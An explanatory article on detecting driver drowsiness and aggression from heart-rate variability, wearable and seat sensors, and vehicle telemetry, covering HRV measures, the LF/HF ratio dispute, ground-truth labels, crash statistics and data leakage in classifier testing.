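# Driver-State Sensing in Vehicles: Inferring Drowsiness and Aggression from Heart Signals and Vehicle Telemetry

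## What does a car try to infer about its driver, and from which signals?

Driver-state sensing is the automatic estimation of a driver's condition, such as sleepiness, stress or aggression, from measurements that a vehicle or a wearable device takes during a drive. The first system in a production car, Volvo's Driver Alert, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's movement within its lane. Many later cars have relied mainly on steering, often combined with the time of day and the length of the trip (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025, *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*). Researchers have since tried heartbeats, skin conductance and images of the face. Software infers the driver's state from these physical signals because they tend to change with it.

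Suppose a driver is two hours into a motorway trip on a warm afternoon. Over twenty minutes, the driver's heart rate, measured by a smartwatch, falls from 74 to 66 beats a minute, and the car records fewer small steering corrections. The car has to infer from these two changes whether the driver is getting drowsy.

A slower heart rate and fewer small steering corrections are both consistent with drowsiness. *Detecting driver fatigue using heart rate variability* (Lu, Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies, six of which compared heart rate in alert and fatigued drivers; five found a lower rate with fatigue and one found no significant change. The European Commission's technical rules for drowsiness warnings, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), list a drop in small steering corrections as a sign of drowsy driving, but they pair it with a rise in large,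 fast corrections, which this car has not registered. Lu and colleagues note that mental workload, emotion, stress, food, temperature and altitude also affect heart signals. A driver who has just left heavy traffic for an empty, straight road has less to do and less to correct, so one harmless change could produce both readings, which would make them weaker evidence together than they appear. The readings justify concluding only that drowsiness has become more likely, by an amount that depends on the hour, last night's sleep, and this driver's usual heart rate and steering.

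### States, moods and habits

Drowsiness, or sleepiness, is a state between waking and sleep in which a driver struggles to stay awake. Fatigue is a broader term for a reduced capacity to drive, whether from lack of sleep, the time of day, or long, monotonous or demanding driving. Researchers have not agreed on one definition of fatigue. *Road Safety Thematic Report* (van Schagen, 2021) collects definitions, some of which describe a feeling, some a bodily change and some a drop in performance. A system that detects one of these will not necessarily detect the others.

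Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep, broken sleep, disorders such as sleep apnoea (in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night), or being active when the body clock favours sleep. Task-related fatigue comes from driving for too long, or from having too much or too little to do at the wheel. In practice, these causes mix. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes three small experiments, with 17 to 19 people each, in which participants felt sleepier after supervising a self-driving car than after driving manually. In the first, the average sleepiness rating on a nine-point scale was 6.9 after supervising and 5.4 after manual driving. The proposed explanation is that the dull task exposed sleepiness that active driving had hidden. The cause matters for a sensing system because an underloaded driver may need something to do, while a sleep-deprived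 one needs sleep. Lu and colleagues suspect that different causes of fatigue affect the heartbeat differently.

Emotions can be described by their arousal and valence. Arousal is how activated the body and mind are, from near sleep to high excitement, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Anger and joy can have the same arousal but differ in valence, so a racing heart alone cannot distinguish a furious driver from a delighted one. A mood is weaker and lasts longer than an emotion, and often isn't about anything in particular. Mood also overlaps with fatigue, and van Schagen notes that tired people get irritated and frustrated more easily.

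Aggression is hard to infer because the word covers both conduct and intent. *A Review of Intelligent Driving Style Analysis Systems* gives one definition based on the vehicle's motion, such as abrupt changes of speed, quick sideways moves and harsh braking. Its other definition is a driver deliberately raising the risk of a collision out of impatience, annoyance, hostility or a wish to save time. A motion sensor can detect harsh braking, but not whether the driver braked out of hostility or to avoid a deer. Surveys use the word even more loosely, so it does little to distinguish one driver from another. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, reported that 96% of US drivers admitted some form of aggressive driving in the past year, with speeding and tailgating among the examples.

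Driving style is how a driver accelerates, brakes, corners and chooses speed, and engineers often classify it as calm, normal or aggressive. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) reserves the term for a "habitual way of driving" characteristic of a driver or group, excluding patterns that come purely from the road or the traffic. Detection systems often apply the same labels to a few minutes of data, so a label describes the driving in those minutes rather than the driver's habit.

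This distinction between a lasting trait and a momentary state applies to both drowsiness and anger. Someone can be prone to dozing off but wide awake now, and *The Influence of Sleep Quality, Vigilance, and Sleepiness on Driving-Related Cognitive Abilities* uses separate questionnaires for the two. *Driving anger and its relationships with type A behavior patterns* follows earlier psychology in treating "driving anger" as a trait, the propensity to become angry at the wheel. In *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving*, Qu, Dai and colleagues (2016) found that even the trait and its expression relate differently to danger. Among 38 drivers in a simulator, those with more trait anger spent longer speeding, while those who expressed anger verbally and physically were more likely to crash. If a driver usually brakes hard, another hard stop is poor evidence that the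 driver is angry today.

### The signals

The two main heart signals are the electrocardiogram (ECG) and photoplethysmography (PPG). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the chest, though some experimenters have built them into steering wheels. PPG, used in smartwatches and wristbands, shines light into the skin to track the pulse of blood beneath it. PPG is more convenient, but movement distorts it more. Both can be used to measure heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive beats.

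Skin conductance rises as the sweat glands become more active, so it mainly tracks arousal and is little help in telling whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Manufacturers already sell bracelets and rings that use it to detect drowsiness, according to *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Kundinger, Sofra and Riener, 2020). Cameras track the eyelids, gaze and head position, but they can fail in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses or sits in an unusual position.

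Telemetry is data from the vehicle about its motion and controls, and how much of it a system receives depends on where the system connects. In a modern car, the electronic units that run the engine, brakes and steering broadcast readings to one another many times a second over an internal network called the CAN (controller area network) bus. These readings commonly include steering angle, brake pressure and the speed of individual wheels, in formats that manufacturers choose and mostly don't publish.

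OBD-II, the second generation of on-board diagnostics, is a standard port and protocol that lets a garage or an owner query the car. A device plugs in, sends a numbered request and gets back a value such as road speed, engine speed or throttle position. People confuse OBD-II with CAN because in most recent cars its requests and replies travel over CAN wiring. The standard requests cover a public list of mostly engine and emissions data, which does not include steering angle. An OBD-II adapter using only those requests could not have supplied the steering evidence in the motorway example, but the carmaker's own software could have. Even the carmaker's steering data is weaker evidence about the driver when the car steers itself, because it then reflects the automation more than the driver.

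### From sensor to action

The wristband study by Kundinger and colleagues shows every step leading to an estimate of the driver's state, and errors can enter at each one. Thirty people took a 45-minute, partly automated ride on a monotonous simulated motorway, wearing a wristband and a medical-grade ECG while a camera filmed their faces.

1. The sensor takes a reading. The wristband sampled the pulse 64 times a second and the ECG sampled the heart 1,000 times a second. A loose strap or a moving arm can hide a beat or create a false one, and a real road adds vibration that the simulator lacked.

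2. Software cleans the signal, and it can remove too little or too much. Suppose a heart beats exactly once a second for five minutes, with no variation at all. If one beat goes missing and the software overlooks the gap, the average heart rate barely moves, but the standard deviation of the intervals jumps from zero to about 58 milliseconds. The heart has apparently become variable.

3. The software reduces a stretch of signal to features, which are summary numbers such as the average heart rate. Kundinger and colleagues calculated 26 of them over a five-minute window that moved forward two seconds at a time. Long windows give steadier numbers and blur short events. At the simulated speed limit of 110 km/h, a car covers about nine kilometres in five minutes.

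4. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, assigns each window to a category. It may have learned the peculiarities of the people in its training data, in which case it will misread somebody new.

5. The category becomes an estimated state, with boundaries that a person chose. Here the researchers folded a six-level scale into two classes, so a "moderately drowsy" participant counted as not drowsy.

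6. The car warns or intervenes. It may sound a chime, speak, brake earlier than usual or bring itself to a stop. A correct estimate can still lead to a bad action, such as a spoken message in the middle of a difficult merge. And the driver may hear the same chime whether the classifier was 55% or 99% sure.

### Ground truth

The classifier needs reference labels for both training and testing. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, but they are imperfect because no instrument measures drowsiness directly and every substitute has a known fault.

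The most common self-rating is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". Level 5 is "neither alert nor sleepy", and 6 is "some signs of sleepiness". A driver at 7 is sleepy but makes no effort to keep awake, while a driver at 8 makes some effort. EU rules require a car's drowsiness warning to correspond to level 8, or optionally 7. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, a retrospective by one of the scale's developers, describes testing the prototype alongside recordings of brain activity and eye movements. The prototype had a top level that everyone could recognise as overpowering sleepiness.

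Self-ratings of sleepiness agree only loosely with objective measures. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* cites a correlation of 0.56 between Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) ratings and a set of reaction-time and brain measures in 16 women, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Drivers also give ratings only every few minutes, and they can misjudge their own state. In the experiments behind *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System*, they did so often enough that the researchers averaged each self-rating with the assessments of two trained operators.

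Observer ratings avoid that problem but have others. Most researchers have observers rate video, but Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013), in *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, put raters in the back of a car on a real motorway. Kundinger and colleagues had two trained people rate one minute of video out of every five, and the pair agreed on 191 of 244 clips, or 78%. Software then searched the full recordings for eye closures of a second or longer and found 201, in 14 of the 30 participants. The researchers then raised 20 of the ratings. Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, point out that many detection systems rely on observer ratings even though doubts remain about how well these match other measures of drowsiness.

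Electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, measures sleep most directly. It can detect the onset of light sleep, but a useful warning has to come before that, and physiological measures often disagree with how sleepy the person feels. The remaining option is eye closure, usually measured as PERCLOS, the percentage of time for which the eyelids cover most of the pupil. According to Lu and colleagues, its relation to felt sleepiness is not straightforward either. Using PERCLOS as the reference also makes camera systems that track eyelids look good, because they measure the same signal they are tested against.

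Two numbers describe how well a detector's output matches the labels. Sensitivity is the share of drowsy cases it detects, and specificity is the share of normal cases it correctly leaves unflagged. If a test contains 50 drowsy stretches and 450 alert ones, and the system flags 40 of the drowsy stretches and 45 of the alert ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, combines the two kinds of error, so a device that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate on the same test despite having a sensitivity of zero.

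It also matters whose data the test uses. In a subject-independent test, the system faces people whose data played no part in its training. The best wristband classifier in Kundinger and colleagues' study reached 92% accuracy when the same people's data appeared in both training and testing, and the best on unseen drivers reached 73%. Part of the gap has a mechanical explanation. Neighbouring five-minute windows, two seconds apart, share more than 99% of their time span, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test. The lower figure is less impressive than it sounds, too. About 79% of all the wristband windows carried the label "not drowsy", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 79% on the pooled data. (The 73% is an average across drivers, so the comparison is only rough.)

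### Fatigue in crash statistics

Ground truth is even harder to establish for crash figures, because usually nobody was observing the driver. According to the European Commission's drowsiness regulation, fatigue is a factor in 10–25% of road crashes in the EU. Van Schagen gives 15–20% for serious crashes and reports that individual studies range from 5% to 50%. The low figures come from police records, and the high ones from researchers who infer fatigue from the circumstances, such as an absence of skid marks.

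US estimates of the share of fatal crashes involving a drowsy driver vary widely by method. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, puts the share at 1.5% in 2023, based on police data. Drowsiness is hard for police to detect because they have no roadside test for it comparable to those for alcohol, and a crash wakes any driver who survives it. *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) uses a statistical model and estimates 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 11.9% to 23.4%. The foundation used in-depth investigations of 20,292 drivers to relate drowsiness to factors such as the hour, the type of crash and the driver's age, then used those relations to estimate whether each car driver in a fatal crash was drowsy.

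When the foundation hid known answers and had the model predict them, the predicted share of drowsy drivers differed from the true share by an average of 0.7 percentage points. But this test could only include drivers whose condition was known, and investigators could not establish it for 82.9% of the drivers who died. The model also assumes that drowsiness plays the same role in fatal crashes as in otherwise similar severe ones. The 17.6% estimate is probably much closer to the truth than the police figure, but more uncertain than its interval indicates. It includes all crashes involving a drowsy driver, whether or not drowsiness caused them.

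Surveys can estimate drowsy driving without crash evidence, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. The National Sleep Foundation's *Drowsy Driving Prevention 2026* (2026) found that 61% of US adult drivers had driven drowsy at least once and that nearly 35 million people did so at least monthly. In the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *AASM Sleep Prioritization Survey* (2025), 41% of respondents said they had at some point felt so sleepy that it affected their ability to drive safely. Macek reports that in another survey, 19.5% of respondents in 2023 said they had driven in the past 30 days while having trouble keeping their eyes open.

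Researchers estimated that 1.57% of ordinary driving is drowsy, or about three drivers in every 200 at any given moment. They examined drivers' eyes on video from a project that had recorded more than 3,500 American volunteers in everyday traffic. The earlier percentages do not measure how much driving is drowsy.

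## How can heartbeats indicate drowsiness?

The heart can beat without any signal from the brain, but two sets of nerves adjust its pace by acting on the sinoatrial node, the tissue that starts each beat. Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up, and parasympathetic nerves, which reach it through the vagus nerve, slow it down. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case. Without either influence, a 40-year-old's heart would beat every 600 milliseconds (ms), or 100 times a minute. At rest, sympathetic activity shortens that interval by about 35 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by about 280 ms. The result is 845 ms between beats, or 71 beats a minute.

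Parasympathetic nerves also act faster than sympathetic nerves. A change in their activity alters the current interval between heartbeats or the next one, while sympathetic changes take about 1.7 seconds to show, and the node smooths out rapid ones. Parasympathetic activity drops when a person breathes in, which speeds up the heart, and recovers when they breathe out, which slows it. Sympathetic activity also fluctuates with each breath, but too quickly for the heart to follow at ordinary breathing rates. The breath-by-breath variation in heartbeat timing therefore comes mostly from the parasympathetic nerves, and drugs that block them abolish it. Slower waves in heartbeat timing, about ten seconds long, come largely from the reflex that corrects small swings in blood pressure.

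As a person passes from wakefulness into non-REM sleep, parasympathetic activity rises, sympathetic activity falls, and heart rate drops, according to *Brain and brain-heart Granger causality during wakefulness and sleep*. Some of these changes may begin early enough to help detect drowsiness. *Minute-Scale Sleep-Onset HRV as a Candidate Risk-Stratification Biomarker for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites an analysis in which very slow heart-rate oscillations weakened minutes before sleep began.

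The pattern varies between people. *Measures of cardiovascular autonomic activity in insomnia disorder*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which heart rate fell at sleep onset in both good sleepers and people with insomnia, but only the good sleepers showed the expected fall in sympathetic activity. People in sleep studies also usually lie down and want to sleep, whereas a drowsy driver sits upright and may be struggling to stay awake. Posture alone changes both sympathetic and parasympathetic activity. More parasympathetic activity, less sympathetic activity or a mixture of the two can produce the same interval between heartbeats, so the cause of a slower heart rate cannot be determined from the rate alone.

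### From beat intervals to HRV

On an ECG, each heartbeat produces a sharp spike called the R wave. The time between consecutive spikes is the RR interval, and every HRV measure starts from a list of N such intervals, RR₁ to RRₙ, in milliseconds. Researchers call these NN ("normal-to-normal") intervals once they have dealt with abnormal beats.

- Mean heart rate = 60,000 ÷ (mean RR), in beats a minute.
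- SDNN = √[ Σ(RRᵢ − mean RR)² ÷ (N − 1) ]. This is the ordinary standard deviation of the intervals, and it includes both fast and slow variation.
- RMSSD = √[ Σ(RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² ÷ (N − 1) ]. It compares each interval with the next, so it mainly reflects fast, parasympathetic variation.
- pNN50 = 100 × (number of successive differences larger than 50 ms) ÷ (N − 1).
- LF power = ∫ P(f) df from 0.04 to 0.15 Hz, and HF power = ∫ P(f) df from 0.15 to 0.40 Hz. P(f) is the power spectrum, which splits the variance of the intervals by frequency. LF stands for low frequency and HF for high frequency. Someone who takes 15 breaths a minute produces a wave at 0.25 Hz, inside the HF band.

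Five heartbeat intervals of 800, 840, 790, 850 and 820 ms have a mean of 820 ms, so the heart rate is about 73 beats a minute. The deviations from the mean are −20, 20, −30, 30 and 0, which gives an SDNN of about 25 ms. The successive differences are 40, −50, 60 and −30. The mean of their squares is 2,150, and its square root gives an RMSSD of about 46 ms. Only one of the four differences is larger than 50 ms, so pNN50 is 25%. Five intervals are far too few to calculate LF or HF power.

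If drowsiness looked like sleep onset, the mean heart rate would fall while RMSSD, pNN50 and HF power rose.

### The dispute over LF/HF

Many drowsiness studies also divide LF power by HF power. In the traditional interpretation, LF power represents sympathetic activity and HF power represents parasympathetic activity, so the ratio measures the "balance" between them and should fall as a driver gets sleepy.

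Billman (2013), in *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance*, argues that this reading rests on four false assumptions: that LF power is mainly sympathetic, that HF power is purely parasympathetic, that sympathetic and parasympathetic activity always change in opposite directions, and that their effects simply add up. The evidence against the first is especially strong. Blocking or cutting the parasympathetic nerves removes at least half of LF power. In one experiment that suppressed both nerve influences on the heart, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 8.4, which a conventional reading would take for sympathetic dominance. LF power has also not tracked direct recordings of sympathetic nerve activity.

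Billman shows the problem with rough weights taken from the literature. If P is parasympathetic activity and S is sympathetic activity, then:

LF = 0.5P + 0.25S and HF = 0.9P + 0.1S

When parasympathetic activity (P) and sympathetic activity (S) are both 1, LF/HF is 0.75. Doubling P or halving S lowers it to 0.66, while doubling both leaves it at 0.75. In the textbook account of falling asleep, P doubles and S halves, which lowers the ratio to 0.61. The balance between P and S has then changed fourfold, but LF/HF, which is supposed to measure that balance, has fallen by less than a fifth.

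Breathing can also change the LF/HF ratio. A relaxed driver who takes eight breaths a minute produces a wave in the heart rate at 0.13 Hz, which falls in the LF band. This raises the ratio, which is traditionally interpreted as greater alertness. Talking disrupts breathing, so a conversation with a passenger can change these measures without any change in sleepiness.

Quigley and colleagues call the use of LF/HF as an index of autonomic balance "no longer tenable", and a 2026 review, *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*, reaches the same conclusion. In the ratio's favour, tilting a person upright raises sympathetic activity, and the LF share of the variation tends to rise with the angle. But Quigley and colleagues note that these correlations rarely exceed 0.7 and that exercise, which also raises sympathetic activity, lowers LF power.

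Engineers still use the ratio. *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* (Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) supplies it to a classifier along with 34 other features. This is defensible because a feature can help a classifier whenever it changes with drowsiness in the data, whatever the reason. But the association may disappear when drivers talk, or when they breathe or sit differently from the people in the training data.

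### How much recording each measure needs

A common rule is to record for ten times as long as the slowest wave of interest. The slowest HF wave lasts about 7 seconds, so measuring HF power takes roughly a minute. The slowest LF wave, at 0.04 Hz, lasts 25 seconds, so the rule requires 250 seconds for LF power. Quigley and colleagues accept about two minutes for LF power and 30 seconds to a minute for HF. A 30-second recording contains only about one cycle of the slowest LF wave, and software can't distinguish that cycle from a one-off drift.

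RMSSD needs a shorter recording because it uses only neighbouring beats. *Effects of ECG Data Length on Heart Rate Variability* cites a study of 3,387 adults in which 10 seconds of ECG were enough for valid RMSSD values, while SDNN needed 30 seconds.

Longer windows detect changes later. If a driver's heart rate dropped suddenly from 74 to 66 beats a minute, a five-minute average would still be about 73 half a minute later, because nine tenths of the window would predate the change. A driver who falls asleep for two seconds at 110 km/h travels 61 metres, but those two seconds make up less than 1% of the window. Updating the result every two seconds, as Kundinger and colleagues did, does not remove the old data from the average. A five-minute HRV measure can therefore warn that a driver is slowly falling asleep, but it will miss one who nods off abruptly.

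Pugliese, Violante and Groppo (2023), in *Real-Time Sleep Prediction Algorithm Using Commercial off the Shelf Wearable Devices*, used a shorter window of 20 seconds of data from a Garmin smartwatch. Their program multiplies each HRV value by the heart rate, tracks the spread of the result, and raises its drowsiness level when the spread keeps declining. They tested it on 15 people in a driving simulator, and a sleep doctor scored full sleep recordings from the tests. The program anticipated 20 of 21 sleep onsets but also raised an alarm in three of the nine cases without sleep onset. In the eight drivers with a listed first sleep onset, the first alarm came between about 1.5 and 24 minutes beforehand. An alarm 24 minutes early could be luck, which is hard to rule out given the false alarms in a third of the cases without sleep onset. Groppo works for Sleep Advice Technologies, the company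 that collaborated on the patented method.

Vaussenat and colleagues used 30-second windows, accepting that their LF values would mostly miss the slower waves. They also measured how fast the RR interval was changing and whether that change was speeding up. Twenty-five people completed 49 simulator sessions of 90 minutes each. When the classifier used the full set of HRV features to compare a moment from the last minute before a crash with an ordinary moment, it ranked the pre-crash moment higher 86% of the time. With only the new rate-of-change features, it did so 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

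The study also reports that detection came 6.8 minutes before a crash on average. But participants crashed 1,591 times, or once every 2.8 minutes of driving. Unless the crashes were tightly clustered, a signal seven minutes before one crash would often have preceded several others, so it is hard to tell which crash it predicted.

### Sensors and missing beats

Measuring HRV accurately requires detecting every beat. If a sensor misses the beat between the 840 ms and 790 ms intervals in the earlier example, the two merge into one interval of 1,630 ms. The successive differences become 830, −780 and −30 ms, and RMSSD rises from 46 to about 658 ms.

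| | True intervals | One beat missing | Long interval split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (ms) | 800, 840, 790, 850, 820 | 800, 1,630, 850, 820 | 800, 815, 815, 850, 820 |
| Mean heart rate | 73 | 59 | 73 |
| SDNN (ms) | 25 | 404 | 18 |
| RMSSD (ms) | 46 | 658 | 24 |
| pNN50 | 25% | 67% | 0% |

A longer recording reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In two minutes of similar heartbeats, one missed beat would still raise RMSSD from 46 to about 105 ms. A missed beat also makes the heart look slower and more variable, the same pattern a detector uses to identify a driver who is falling asleep.

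False extra beats are easy to repair, because adding the two short intervals together restores the true one exactly. For a missed beat, Quigley and colleagues prefer that a person find it in the original trace and mark it by hand, which nobody can do in a moving car. Software can instead estimate the beat's position from neighbouring beats or split the long interval into equal parts. Splitting corrects the heart rate but leaves RMSSD at about half its true value, as the last column of the table shows.

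Some irregular beats are real, such as ectopic beats, which start outside the sinoatrial node and are often harmless. An ectopic beat may reset the heart's rhythm, in which case the researchers recommend removing that stretch of data. A driver who has many ectopic beats will be difficult for any HRV system to assess, however good the sensor.

Chest ECG gives the cleanest signal. Its R wave is sharp enough for software to time it to within a millisecond at 1,000 samples a second. The signal fails when an electrode comes loose or a cable pulls, but the main drawback is that drivers would have to put on the electrodes before every trip.

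Steering-wheel electrodes record an ECG through the hands, and the usual design needs both hands on the wheel. In *Impact of Missing Inter-Beat Intervals on Heart Rate Variability Features*, Styanidis, Lourenço and colleagues had recordings from such a wheel and from chest electrodes, made in two driving simulators. They used the chest data because the wheel lost the signal whenever a driver let go. To imitate a driver lifting a hand, they deleted 15% or 30% of the intervals between heartbeats in each two-minute window, either at random or in blocks. Their best classifier's accuracy fell only from 79% to between 74% and 77% when the same people were in the training and test data.

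That result is encouraging for gaps that software recognises, because deleting an interval leaves the others correct. An unnoticed missing beat, however, creates a false interval. The researchers also left out LF and HF power because gaps distort the spectrum.

Seat sensors can record the heart's voltage through clothing because the body and a conductive patch in the backrest act as the two plates of a capacitor. In the system that Vaussenat and colleagues built, the signal deteriorates when the driver leans forward or shifts position. Polyester generates more static than cotton, and smaller people may press too lightly against the seat. The electrodes detected R waves with more than 94% accuracy under normal simulated driving. At 73 beats a minute, even a 5% error rate would mean three or four wrong beats each minute, so the software that cleans the signal matters as much as the sensor.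 The team discarded 8.3% of the recording even though the simulator lacked the vibration of a real car.

Wrist PPG times the rounded peak of the pulse, which is harder to time than an ECG's R wave. The pulse's travel time from the heart also varies as blood vessels tighten, relax or stiffen with age, so even a perfect wrist sensor would measure slightly different intervals from an ECG. Wrist movement can disturb the signal too, and skin colour can affect the green light that many watches use. For the same 27 people on a simulated ride in a self-driving car, Kundinger and colleagues obtained 18,614 labelled windows from the wristband, 38% fewer than the 29,994 from the chest ECG.

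### Detecting departures from normal

Even with clean data, a system has to decide which changes mean drowsiness. *Heart Rate Variability-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection and Its Validation With EEG* (Fujiwara et al., 2019) modelled normal HRV and treated a departure from it as a warning sign, so the program did not have to be taught what drowsiness looks like.

They tracked eight HRV features with multivariate statistical process control, a technique that factories use to notice when a machine starts to behave oddly. The standard version begins with data from normal operation, in this case driving while awake. It finds the few directions in which the features usually vary together, and then calculates two numbers for each new reading:

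- T² = Σ(tⱼ² ÷ λⱼ), where tⱼ is the reading's position along direction j and λⱼ is the normal variance in that direction. A high T² means that the features are varying together in the usual way, but by an unusual amount.
- Q = the squared distance between the reading and the closest point that the usual directions can reproduce. A high Q means that the features no longer fit together as they normally do.

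In a simple example, the system uses only two features, heart rate and RMSSD, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8. A reading with heart rate one standard deviation above average and RMSSD one below fits the usual pattern, with a T² of 1.1 and a Q of zero. In another reading, both are one standard deviation below average. Neither value would be unusual by itself, but Q is 2, ten times its normal average of 0.2. The system raises an alarm when T² or Q exceeds a limit derived from the normal data.

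The team tested the method on 34 people in a driving simulator. A sleep specialist used EEG recordings to identify when participants entered N1, the lightest stage of sleep. The method detected drowsiness before 12 of the 13 N1 episodes (92%) and gave 1.7 false alarms an hour.

With only thirteen episodes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to almost 100%, assuming the episodes were independent. False alarms averaged one every 35 minutes, which many drivers would find hard to tolerate. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since a driver can be dangerously sleepy without reaching N1.

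The main advantage of this approach is that it learns from alert driving, which is easier to record than drowsy driving. Recordings of 34 people produced only 13 usable episodes of drowsiness. The approach's weakness is that events other than drowsiness, such as a phone call, a near miss or a run of missed beats, can also push HRV outside its normal range. The choice of normal data matters too. A model built from other people's data may flag a healthy driver with an uncommon heart rhythm, while a personal model needs a period when that driver is known to be alert.

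*Development of a drowsy driving detection method based on self-attention autoencoder* (Hori, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea directly to the sequence of RR intervals, without the HRV formulas. This later study, whose team included Fujiwara, used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a signal and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal heartbeats rebuilds abnormal ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the warning signal. In a simulator, the method had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.12, better than methods using HRV features. The standard features may therefore discard useful information about the order and timing of beats. The false positive rate of 0.12 is not comparable with Fujiwara's 1.7 an hour, because the number of false alarms per hour depends on how often the system makes a decision. At one independent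 decision a minute, a rate of 0.12 would mean about seven false alarms an hour.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of both alert and drowsy driving learns what separates the two states. It can therefore learn which direction of change matters and, with suitable examples, ignore changes that are unusual but harmless. Styanidis and colleagues trained three classifiers on data from 20 people who drove during the day and again at night, after being awake since early morning. The drivers rated their own sleepiness on the Karolinska scale, and any window above level 6 counted as drowsy. Before any heartbeats were deleted, the best classifier was right 79% of the time when the test included people from the training data, but 56% of the time on people who were not in that data. Deleting heartbeats made little difference for these new drivers because accuracy was already so low.

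The features that Kundinger and colleagues selected suggest one reason for such drops. When the same people appeared in training and testing, the selection procedure yielded only time-domain features. Every wristband selection included the average heart rate, and the ECG selections consisted of the highest and lowest heart rates or intervals. These values vary widely between people, so a classifier could score well by identifying a driver who was often drowsy in the training data, without learning much about drowsiness.

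Personal calibration should help with this, but perhaps not for everyone. When Styanidis and colleagues plotted each participant's HRV separately, one person's alert and drowsy windows formed distinct groups, while another's overlapped heavily.

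## How reliable is heart-based drowsiness detection on real roads?

The largest study in the review by Lu and colleagues took place on real roads, and its classifiers did badly on drivers who were not in the training data. *Heart Rate Variability for Classification of Alert Versus Sleep Deprived Drivers* (Persson, Jonasson and colleagues, 2021) combined three experiments in which 86 people drove both alert and sleep-deprived. Two experiments used motorways and the third used a rural road, with each drive lasting 90 or 135 minutes. Drivers rated their sleepiness on the KSS every five minutes, and the researchers used these ratings as the ground truth for HRV measured over five-minute windows.

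They trained four standard classifiers. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 85% of the time with two levels of sleepiness and 64% with three. When they trained on all drivers but one, tested on the driver left out, and repeated this for each driver, accuracy was 44%. Results were worst for the severely sleepy class.

Lu and colleagues' summary of the study shows that the 44% is for three classes, not two. Moving to new drivers therefore lowered accuracy from 64% to 44%, while the drop from 85% to 64% came from using three classes instead of two. If the classes are equally common, a random guess is right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three, so 44% is better than chance.

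The 44% accuracy may be no better than guessing, because Lu and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 66%. If these are averages over the three classes, as is usual, they are what guessing produces. If a program ignores the heartbeats and labels a share *a* of the windows "alert", *b* "somewhat sleepy" and *c* "severely sleepy", its sensitivities for the three classes are *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1 and so average 33%. Its specificities are 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and 1 − *c*, which average 67%. It could reach 44% accuracy by always answering "alert" if 44% of the windows were alert.

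The failure on severely sleepy drivers matters most because EU rules require a warning at KSS level 8. Drivers may have spent too little time in that state to provide enough examples. People at levels 8 and 9 are also, by definition, making an effort to stay awake, which may affect the heart.

### Recognising the driver instead of the state

In the test that gave 64%, windows from the same driver could appear in both the training and test data. This is data leakage, because the classifier is trained on information it would not have about a new customer. It can then score well by recognising a person, or even one particular drive.

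Suppose Anna's heart rate averages 60 beats a minute on an alert daytime drive and 57 on a sleepy night drive. Ben's averages 75 by day, when he is alert, and 78 at night, when he is sleepy. Within each drive, the rate stays within one beat of its average. Researchers cut the four drives into windows, shuffle them and keep a fifth for testing. A random forest can learn that 56–58 means sleepy, 59–61 alert, 74–76 alert and 77–79 sleepy, and so classify every test window correctly.

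The classifier has learned nothing general about sleepiness, since Anna's heart slowed at night and Ben's sped up. Suppose Carla now buys the car. Her heart rate is 78 beats per minute when she is alert and 75 when she is sleepy, so the classifier mislabels every window of her heart-rate data.

This example also shows that recording everyone in both states does not prevent leakage. Anything that differs between two drives, such as a warmer cabin, a heavy meal or a slightly shifted electrode, can reveal which drive a window came from. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that no person or driving session appear in both training and testing. Of the 11 detection studies they reviewed, they name only three that tested on people left out of training.

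Three teams have published accuracy both with and without the test drivers in the training data:

| Study | Setting | Classes | Same drivers in training and test | Unseen drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persson and colleagues | Real roads | 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Styanidis and colleagues | Simulator | 2 | 79% | 56% |
| Kundinger and colleagues, ECG | Simulator | 2 | 97% | 79% |
| Kundinger and colleagues, wristband | Simulator | 2 | 92% | 73% |

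The loss is around 20 percentage points each time, even though the sensors, settings and labels differ. Results based only on shuffled windows probably overstate how well a system would work for a driver it wasn't trained on, but subtracting 20 points from every published figure would be unwise.

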